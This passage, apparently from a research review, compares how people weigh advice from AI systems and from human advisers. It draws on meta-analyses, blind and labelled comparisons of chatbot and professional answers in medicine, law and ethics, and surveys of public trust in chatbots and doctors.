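In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI system and another online worker, each with a record of scoring higher than most earlier participants. People gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second, the advisers were a group of experts in art education and an algorithm that pooled online workers' answers. People gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45. In both experiments, how expert people thought each adviser was statistically explained the whole difference in weight. Whether the questions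 were analytical or about creativity made no clear difference.

The samples behind this reversal were small. Hou and Jung recruited 120 people for each experiment and kept 47 and 36 after applying preregistered exclusion rules. They also changed both descriptions at once, so the results don't show how much of the reversal came from describing the human more favorably and how much from describing the algorithm less favorably.

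Labels can affect which adviser people prefer even when the credentials match. The AI and the online worker had the same record, and people still preferred the AI. In an older study listed by Hou and Jung, a financial expert and a statistical model were both described with the phrase "makes good stock price predictions", and people preferred the expert. "Artificial intelligence system" probably suggests more competence than "another worker", and "financial expert" more than "statistical model". Explicit figures can outweigh the labels. Bigman and Gray's studies mostly found aversion to machines making moral decisions, but people preferred the computer when it had a 95% success rate and the doctor had 75%.

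The experiments that show algorithm appreciation mostly compared advice from machines with advice from strangers who had no special knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether someone would take a machine's advice over their own doctor's.

### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies that compared how people respond to AI and to humans across 93 decision contexts, from cancer diagnosis to fraud detection. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a person at the task and the task doesn't seem to require treating them as individuals.

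One version of the analysis splits the contexts at the median on each dimension. The figures below are Cohen's d, which measures in standard deviations the gap between responses to AI and to humans. Positive values mean that responses favoured AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

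Seeing an AI as more capable is associated with a shift of 0.9 standard deviations in its favour when personal treatment matters less, but almost no shift when it matters more. If this relationship is causal, telling people how accurate a system is should make them more willing to use it for sorting data but have little effect on their willingness to use it for therapy.

The average across the four groups, weighted by their number of effects, is roughly −0.3, or about −0.2 after Qin and colleagues remove eight outliers. Overall, people in these studies modestly favoured humans. This average is less informative than the differences between the groups because it depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study.

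The two-part account holds among the better-conducted studies. It also largely holds without the outliers, although the −0.70 shrinks to −0.47. Qin and colleagues also had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each context was. When these ratings replaced either or both of the original dimensions, the account no longer predicted when people preferred AI. Whether a task is logical or emotional therefore seems to matter less than whether people think the machine is good at it and whether they want individual attention.

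The account is a weak guide to any particular study, though. In the one group of studies where people favour AI on average, 80% of new results are expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. If results follow a bell curve, almost three in ten studies in that group would still show a preference for humans. The comparison is also between different studies, which varied in many ways besides the two dimensions.

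MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) also reports that people responded more favourably to physical robots than to algorithms. Responses to AI were more favourable in countries with low unemployment and less favourable in countries with more education and internet use. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. That is plausible, but a comparison of countries can't show that the people worried about their jobs are the ones who object.

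### Do people criticise AI and then follow it anyway?

MIT Sloan also reports that AI fared better when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Another large meta-analysis, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It pooled 943 effects from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms in roles that people could fill. Its overall effect, a correlation of −0.127 (Cohen's d of about −0.26), is roughly the same as in the analysis MIT Sloan describes.

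| Response to the automated agent | Number of effects | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How warm it seems | 66 | −0.227 |
| How competent it seems | 88 | −0.135 |
| Intention to use it | 42 | −0.217 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | 51 | −0.021 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | 24 | −0.014 |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose them and buy from them as they would from people. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because only about a tenth of the effects concern behaviour. For choosing the agent, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.07, so there could still be a penalty for machines nearly as large as the overall one.

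A third meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* by Jin, Yang and colleagues, supports Qin and colleagues on this point. It separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated AI and human advice about equally, but decision-makers preferred human advice. The preference was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. This account relies on the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which gives no effect sizes and so doesn't show how large the preference is.

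The two analyses probably conflict partly because they measured different things. Jin and colleagues' bystanders judge the content, such as whether a health plan is good. Many of the ratings in Gelbrich and colleagues' analysis are of the agent, including how warm and humanlike it seems. People can rate a machine low on warmth and still rate its health plan highly. "Being more likely to adopt a plan" may also mean only that people say they would adopt it. Gelbrich and colleagues would count that as an intention, and they too found that intentions favour humans. If most of Jin and colleagues' decision-makers were stating intentions, both analyses could be right.

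That explanation fits the results of Qin and colleagues less well, because they coded each outcome as an attitude or a behaviour and still found AI faring worse on behaviour. Their studies covered a wider range of situations, including job interviews, self-driving cars and moral decisions, while Gelbrich and colleagues kept to settings resembling customer service. Studies that measure behaviour may also use different tasks, and compare AI with different people, than studies that measure attitudes. Resolving the disagreement would require recoding all the studies with one scheme that separates ratings of the advice, ratings of the adviser, stated intentions and actual choices.

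The outcome measure can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Hou and Jung measured behaviour the same way in both experiments and got opposite results by changing who the advisers were. Gelbrich and colleagues also found across studies that algorithms did worse in roles that call for high expertise, such as a doctor's, than in roles like recommending a clothing size. Algorithms did better for practical choices than pleasurable ones. Chatbots did better when the situation was embarrassing, such as buying an antifungal treatment, perhaps because people don't expect a machine to judge them.

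Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found that aversion to AI had almost disappeared in the most recent studies they covered, and that it was weaker in more realistic studies. Gelbrich and colleagues also found that it weakened over time for chatbots and algorithms, though their search ended in June 2023. But Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 1,191 effects and found that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

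### Company AI, personal AI and a human expert

An employee may get a recommendation from the company's system and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri tested how much weight people give to each of these sources and to a human expert. As part of a university course, 69 people played a city manager forecasting figures such as the number of applications for a grant. They saw advice from a company AI (the city's own decision-support system), a personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

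Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight per source to everyone's forecasts. The weights, with their wide margins of error in parentheses, were 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) for the company AI, 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) for the personal AI and 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) for the expert.

Averaging each person's weight of advice instead reverses the order, giving 0.38 for the company AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The two methods differ in how much each round counts. Leaving aside the limits that keep it between 0 and 1, the fitted weight is

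fitted weight = Σ (gap² × weight of advice) / Σ gap²

where the gap is the distance between a person's first forecast and the advice. A round with a gap of 100 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 10. The second method gives every person equal influence, whatever their gaps. None of its differences between sources was statistically significant.

Everyone also saw the sources in the same order, with two rounds per source and different forecasting tasks for each, so even a clear difference between sources could have come from the tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people prefer a company's AI or an expert. It does suggest that an expert label won't always give human advice the large advantage that Hou and Jung found.

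When both AI systems gave advice at once, people put a weight of 0.37 on the company AI's advice, 0.28 on the personal AI's, and 0.35 on their own first forecast. To test whether people would make an effort to get advice, a later part of the experiment required them to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 20% when it had ten and they had eight seconds. Some of those failures were people who tried and ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds. Studies that show advice automatically don't measure the effect of this effort, which may determine which adviser people use outside the laboratory.

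### Conditions that favour each adviser

The table shows how well the evidence supports each condition. "Strong" means several experiments isolated the condition and had consistent results, while "weak" means the evidence is a single small study or an indirect comparison.

| Condition | Who gains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The human is an ordinary stranger or a crowd, and the answer is a number | AI | Strong for short online tasks: Logg and colleagues and Hou and Jung agree |
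| The human is oneself | The human, though most people still chose the algorithm | Moderate: one direct test with 403 people, before any feedback |
| The human is an expert | Human | Moderate: Hou and Jung's small experiment, and the pattern across studies in Gelbrich and colleagues |
| The person taking advice is a professional forecaster | Neither | Weak: one sample of 70 |
| AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary | AI | Moderate: Qin and colleagues pooled many studies, but results vary widely |
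| Personal treatment seems necessary | Human | Moderate to strong: the same analysis, plus Longoni and colleagues' medical experiments |
| The choice is practical, not for pleasure | AI | Moderate: a comparison across studies |
| The situation is embarrassing | Chatbot | Weak: a comparison across studies, few of them on embarrassing situations |
| People must act on the advice, not just rate it | Disputed | The three meta-analyses conflict |
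| The AI is the company's own and the human is an expert | Unclear | Weak: the order depends on how one averages |

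## Do people prefer chatbots to doctors and other professionals?

In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the advice was a single number, so participants had little to judge it by except its source. Chatbots and professionals give advice in sentences, and people also respond to how the advice reads. Researchers use two designs to separate these influences. In a blind comparison, participants read a chatbot's text and a professional's text without knowing who wrote either. In a labelled comparison, they see a source label, and in the best-controlled version everyone reads the same text and only the label differs between participants.

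People tend to rate a chatbot's text at least as highly as a professional's when a study hides the source, but they tend to rate the same text lower when they think a machine wrote it.

### Medical answers without a label

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine platform. They put the same questions to a version of GPT-3, an LLM from about 2022. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers used the grades to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 of the doctors' replies. About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person read ten questions with one answer apiece.

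In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance: they were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy AI answers. They were about equally confident whether they guessed right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers, which had no labels. The figures are average ratings out of 5, except for the share judged valid.

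| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Easy to understand | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers on every measure except willingness to follow the advice, where the differences could be due to chance. They found the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' and otherwise rated them about the same.

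Lay readers often had little basis for judging the answers. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air around the collapsed lung. According to the AI, the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. To someone without medical training, the AI's answer sounds as sensible as the doctor's.

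MIT Media Lab's summary of *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025) warns of "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Physicians answered yes, maybe or no to whether each AI answer was accurate, and an answer with three maybes and a yes counted as low accuracy. They knew they were grading an AI. When three of them later graded the doctors' replies as well, they rated the AI as clearly less accurate, but six other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors' replies that people compared them with.

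The doctors' replies were also easy to match. They averaged 47 words, about the same as the AI's. One starts by copying the patient's question, and another, on how to tape fingers for football, is full of typing errors. A doctor in a clinic would ask questions before answering. The study is good evidence that lay people can't tell an old LLM from a doctor writing quick forum replies, and that they don't notice errors physicians notice, but it isn't evidence that they would prefer a chatbot to a consultation. The 44% figure is also out of date, because current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.

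### The same medical advice under different names

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their real source. The labels mostly made little difference, though people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. With only 100 people divided among three labels, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

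In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two studies with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy, but participants were told the replies came from a physician, an AI or both together.

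In the first study, people rated the replies as 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic when the label said they came from a physician rather than an AI. These differences are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the physician label would rate reliability higher than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand, so they didn't rate the AI lower on everything.

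People rated the "both together" version, which added a physician to the AI, no higher than the AI version. This seems to conflict with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI supported a doctor's decision. Who appears to be in charge most likely explains the difference. In Longoni and colleagues' study, the doctor made the decision, while in Reis and colleagues' second study, the doctor revised what a chatbot had written. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination more after being assured that humans would keep the final say.

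But even a doctor who is clearly in charge may lose some trust by using AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults judged a physician. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when the physician used it for administration and 3.15 when the physician used it for treatment. Ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy fell too. People presumably don't think that a doctor's paperwork affects the diagnosis, so some of the drop looks like a general reaction to the word "AI".

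At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues also measured behaviour by recording whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly written the replies. Of those who had seen the physician label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who had seen the AI label and 22.9% of those who had seen both. The difference between the first two figures has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the AI label could still have made people modestly less likely to save the link. Saving a link also shows only curiosity. Still, the result resembles the pattern in Gelbrich and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people said less favourable things about machines but chose them almost as often.

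### Who trusts an "AI nurse"?

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 US adults read health advice labelled as coming from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The study took place in July 2025 and used one question about diet and another about chest pain. Participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They were also somewhat more likely to say that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice.

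Participants responded no more favourably to an AI described as a medical specialist than to ChatGPT. But each participant saw only one source, and they might have favoured the specialist if they had seen both side by side. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't say where the advice had come from. Many people don't notice labels outside an experiment, so the average effect of a label is probably smaller there.

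People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Landrum and colleagues measured scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". For the human nurse the correlation was −0.08, which could be chance. They suggest that sceptics may see AI as independent of the medical establishment. That doesn't explain why scepticism wasn't linked to ratings of ChatGPT (−0.04), which is further from the medical establishment than an AI nurse. The analysis was exploratory, and the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI could win over people who avoid doctors.

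### Lawyers and LLMs

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) used both designs on the same legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. GPT-4o and a lawyer specialising in the relevant area answered each question. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK each read nine of the lawyers' answers and nine of GPT-4o's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. Half of the participants knew who had written each answer.

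| | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the LLM's advice. A second experiment with 78 people repeated this result with a smaller gap (7.08 for the LLM and 6.82 for the lawyers). When people knew the source, the gap almost vanished, mainly because the lawyers' ratings were higher. Zhang and Gosline found similar favouritism towards humans in advertising, where a human label raised ratings and an AI label didn't lower them. The evidence that the label changed the gap is weak, with 50 people in each group and a p-value of 0.04.

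It isn't clear what people liked about the LLM's text. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, against 170), but a standard readability formula scored them as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers hedge because clients can sue them, while LLMs' answers tend to sound confident.

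People may still guess the source of an answer when it is hidden. In a third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. Such guesses can affect ratings even when they are wrong. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) reports that trained mental health clinicians couldn't distinguish GPT-4's psychological advice from advice by a newspaper's experts, but gave higher ratings to the advice they believed an expert had written.

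### Moral advice

People's reluctance to ask an AI for moral advice is much stronger than their dislike of the advice it gives. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and had it answer the same dilemmas. They divided 642 people into three groups.

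The first group read only the dilemmas and preferred advice from an AI over advice from a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice, knowing who had written each, and picked the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read both without knowing the sources and picked the AI's as more useful 53.7% of the time.

The label accounts for the difference of about seven percentage points between the second and third groups. The 19-point difference between the first and second is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to participants seeing how good the advice was, but they acknowledge that the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, and the second said which advice was more useful. Someone could think the AI gave the better answer and still prefer to ask a person.

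*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) found that people who learned an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent, but rated the advice as highly as before and were as willing to follow it. They were still less likely to choose an AI as their adviser. Reis and colleagues, however, found that an AI label lowered ratings of the advice itself, so people don't always judge advice separately from its author.

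Other blind comparisons also favour the LLM. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people saw questions from ten well-known columns and thought ChatGPT's replies were more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing the source. According to Meincke and colleagues, the participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations, but the human ones came from philosophy undergraduates. In the comparison with Appiah, the LLM did little better than he did.

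In Meincke and colleagues' pilot study, 11 ethics experts from universities and the clergy chose between the two replies without knowing the sources. They picked the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, which could be chance, while lay people picked it 59.6% of the time. Lay people's preference for the AI therefore doesn't seem to come only from missing flaws that experts would see, though 11 experts are too few to be sure.

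### Personal advice

In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked people whether they would rather get advice from AI or a human on ten topics, using a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 80.6 for relationships, 66.0 for legal questions, 65.1 for health and 63.1 for finance. Technology, at 46.1, was the only topic where the average favored AI.

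They then tested relationship advice, the topic on which people most wanted a human. In one study, 168 people rated a reply from ChatGPT and a reply from one of 95 online workers, without knowing the sources, and preferred ChatGPT's. In another, everyone read the same ChatGPT reply, but some thought an online worker had written it. The table compares ChatGPT's lead in the first study with how much the ChatGPT label lowered ratings in the second.

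| Rating | ChatGPT's lead, source hidden | Cost of the ChatGPT label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Effectiveness | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Authenticity | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants. ChatGPT's text raised quality ratings about three times as much as the ChatGPT label lowered them, but the label lowered authenticity ratings about twice as much as the text raised them. Someone who wants good wording for a difficult message might therefore still prefer ChatGPT after learning the source, while someone who wants to feel understood by another person probably wouldn't.

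The main test used a single ChatGPT reply, though Osborne and Bailey got the same result with replies from two other LLMs. The human advisers were online workers, not counsellors, so these studies don't show that people would prefer an LLM's relationship advice to a therapist's or a close friend's.

### When a chatbot and a doctor disagree

Outside experiments, people don't have to choose one adviser. Many ask a chatbot about their symptoms and then see a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice. When the AI and the doctor disagreed, the interviewees rarely sided with the AI. Most asked the doctor questions or saw another doctor.

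One interviewee's dentist recommended extracting a painful tooth. The patient was afraid of extraction and asked to try irrigation first, having learned from an AI the night before that it might relieve the pain. The dentist agreed. In this case, the AI's advice helped the patient request an alternative rather than overrule the dentist.

In a more serious case, an AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor but continued to rely on doctors for confirmation and treatment.

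Many interviewees hid their use of AI from their doctors. One feared the doctor would take it as mistrust and treat them differently. Those who mentioned it generally said their doctors responded well and explained more, though people may have been more open with doctors they expected to be receptive.

Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had both consulted an AI about their health and seen a health professional in the previous six months. Those who said AI assessments matched their doctors' diagnoses tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.44). But the AI consultation and the visit didn't have to concern the same illness, and people who trust everyone would produce the same correlation. The survey didn't ask about disagreements, so the only evidence about them comes from the interviews. Two-thirds of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25, and all were describing their own past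 behaviour. They may have sided with AI more often than they remembered or wished to admit, for instance by never going to the doctor.

### Does either preference depend on the advice being right?

People prefer chatbots' advice in blind comparisons because of the text itself, but when the sources are labelled they prefer professionals' advice, largely because of the label. They can have either preference even when the advice they prefer is wrong.

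An experiment found that style alone can change how people rate financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote each piece of advice in three styles: the neutral, analytical tone of an AI assistant, the structured approach of a financial planner, and the informal voice of an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same. When the advice was unlabelled, people rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation.

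This is the reverse of the usual blind result, and it suggests that people like certain kinds of writing, whoever produces them. The researchers designed the AI style, so the result doesn't mean that people dislike how real chatbots write. A chatbot can also adopt the planner's style on request, as GPT-4 did with Appiah's. Falsely labeling the AI-style text as written by a planner or a forum also raised its ratings for fit and overall quality, both by 0.42 standard deviations.

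Accurate advice can also lose credibility when it is surprising. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others got advice that the researchers describe as accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 and the surprising advice at 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs. This difference was similar whoever gave the advice.

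The penalty was larger for chest pain (0.48) than for diet (0.20), which may be reasonable. An unnecessary hospital visit wastes an afternoon, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, so a cautious reader should want more evidence before accepting the reassuring answer. Even so, people were judging the advice against what they already believed, and an adviser is most useful when those beliefs are wrong.

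Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the legal advice was correct, but in some of their examples the lawyer's and the LLM's answers differ in ways that would matter to a client. In one, a council has refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to build a timber one. The lawyer said that a fence within the height rules usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour outside special cases such as conservation areas. The LLM's advice was to comply with the council to avoid possible fines. An owner who follows the wrong advice either gives up a fence they were entitled to build or risks having to take it down, and they couldn't tell from the wording which answer is wrong.

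Only Shekar and colleagues compared participants' ratings of answers with the answers' graded accuracy. Their participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers 0.20 points more than low-accuracy ones on a five-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This difference may reflect a slight ability to notice errors, or only differences in how the answers were written.

When everyone reads the same text, a label's effect can't come from differences in the answer's accuracy. Still, readers who can't check an answer have good reason to consider who wrote it. Giving a chatbot's answers less credit is sensible if doctors are right more often, but it leads to worse decisions if the chatbot is right more often. These studies didn't give participants either adviser's track record, so people had to rely on their existing beliefs about doctors and AI, which may have been years out of date.

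## Where does the public rank AI among its advisers?

Surveys that cover both human advisers and AI can show where AI ranks among the advisers people already have, whereas experiments with pairs of answers show only which answer people prefer. Few surveys cover both, and most of those that do are about health. They mainly record how much people say they trust each adviser, which can differ from how much they rely on it, although some also record whom people have consulted.

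### Above politicians, below family doctors

The broadest comparison comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. Each round asks about 1,000 people around the world how much they trust or distrust AI chatbots, and various people and institutions, to act in their best interests. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* draws on four rounds between March and August 2025. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. Faith and community leaders ranked lower, and the share of people who distrusted them was 13 percentage points higher than the share who distrusted chatbots.

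The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Fifty-five percent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, while about 34% trusted AI companies. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because the question about companies was whether they would "do what is right".

Trusting an adviser to act in one's interests is different from expecting it to be right. Someone might think a chatbot has no reason to cheat them but is often wrong, or that a politician is well informed but serves her donors. Chatbots could therefore outrank politicians on this question even if people thought the politicians knew more.

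The project's best-known figure is also unclear. According to the index, 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an article about the fourth round, separately reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and that 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If the index took its 58% from there, that figure isn't the share who trust chatbots more. The share who trusted their chatbot but not their officials could be from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted the chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. Another post by the Collective Intelligence Project, about a round of roughly the same size, reports that 50% trusted their chatbot.

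When asked more directly, only 38% of people in the fourth round agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

The index's participants probably use AI much more than most people do. They come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and 67% of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The questions and countries differ, but the gap is very large. If heavy users think better of AI, the sample favours chatbots, which would make family doctors' lead over chatbots more convincing and chatbots' lead over politicians less convincing.

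### Which source of health information is accurate?

For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025, using the Pew Research Center's nationally representative panel. People rated the accuracy of each source they ever used for health information, rather than its good intentions.

| Source | Adults who use it at least sometimes | Users who call it extremely or very accurate |
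|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% | 65% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% |
| Government health agencies | 45% | 25% |
| People with a similar health issue | 66% | 22% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% |
| News organisations and journalists | 46% | 13% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% |

Chatbots came fifth of seven for accuracy, well behind health care providers. They did much better on convenience, where 48% of their users rated them highly, about the same as for providers (49%). People who often got health information from chatbots thought better of them, and 45% called the information highly accurate. That is still 20 points below the accuracy rating providers got from all their users.

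The UK results are similar. In an Ipsos poll for the Academy of Medical Sciences, 49% of UK adults said they trusted their GP most for health information, 37% chose the National Health Service website and 1% chose AI tools. This question may understate trust in AI because it doesn't count people who would rank AI second. But only 13% called AI-generated health information trustworthy, fewer than the 16% who regularly used AI for it.

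### Two international health surveys

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 16,009 people online in 16 countries in February and March 2026. It asked how much they trusted various people to tell the truth about health issues and about how best to protect the public's health. Of those surveyed, 80% trusted their own doctor, 73% trusted medical scientists and experts, 64% trusted friends and family, 44% trusted government leaders and 38% trusted journalists. Edelman's published ranking doesn't include AI.

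A different question does allow a comparison. In 13 of the countries, Edelman asked whether people had ever let advice or information from each source influence a decision about their own health. It gives the answers separately for people who believed none, one or two, or at least three of six disputed claims, such as that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk. Weighting the three groups by size gives these approximate totals:

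| Source | Has influenced a personal health decision |
|---|---|
| Own doctor | 82% |
| Medical scientists and experts | 67% |
| Friends and family | 60% |
| Government health officials | 43% |
| Online creators with medical training | 33% |
| AI platforms | 27% |
| Online creators without medical training | 23% |

AI ranks low partly because many people have never asked it about their health. Only 35% of people across the 16 countries used AI to manage their health, with national figures from 19% to 65%. AI had influenced far more of the people who believed at least three of the disputed claims (46%) than of those who believed none (13%). Doctors had influenced at least 80% of people regardless of how many claims they believed, so the people most open to AI were not replacing their doctors with it.

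Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* reports that 64% of people believe someone "without formal medical training" who knows how to use AI can do at least one of five tasks as well as "a trained healthcare professional", or better. People could pick any number of the tasks, and the 64% includes everyone who picked at least one.

No task came close to a majority. Answering general medical questions got 37%, deciding whether someone needs to see a professional 27%, performing basic procedures 22%, choosing treatment 21% and diagnosing illness 17%. In the US and the UK, only 9% chose diagnosis. Most people therefore don't believe AI can match doctors at the work they normally see a doctor for.

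CUNY SPH's *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (2026) summarises an online survey of 31,000 adults, which researchers at the City University of New York's public health school led in August and September 2025. Medical providers were the most common choice of trusted source, at 40.7%, followed by checking several sources (31.2%), government (21.6%) and family or friends (6.5%). The four figures add up to 100%, so AI evidently wasn't one of the options, which makes this survey also easy to misread.

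Separately, 58.3% said they would be likely to accept AI-generated health information. Comparing this with the 40.7% figure doesn't show that people trust AI more than doctors, because someone could accept AI's information and still trust a doctor more. The 40.7% also leaves out people who trust doctors but prefer to check several sources.

Acceptance was above 75% in China, India, Pakistan and Indonesia, and below 50% in 11 countries, including the UK, France, Russia and Japan. There was no matching question about doctors, so these figures don't show where people prefer AI to doctors.

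### What do Americans do with a chatbot's health advice?

KFF measured behaviour as well as trust in a nationally representative poll of 1,343 US adults, conducted online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 80% had sought health information or advice from a professional, 68% from a search engine and 32% from an AI tool or chatbot. Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some people who don't count themselves as AI users may still have read AI-generated advice.

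The most common use of AI was looking up symptoms or conditions, which 27% of all adults had done for their physical health. Fewer had used it to explain test results or diagnoses (19%) or to help decide whether to seek medical care (16%).

Of those who used AI for physical health advice, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who used it for mental health advice. About 12% of all adults, but 21% of those under 30, asked AI about their physical health and didn't follow up.

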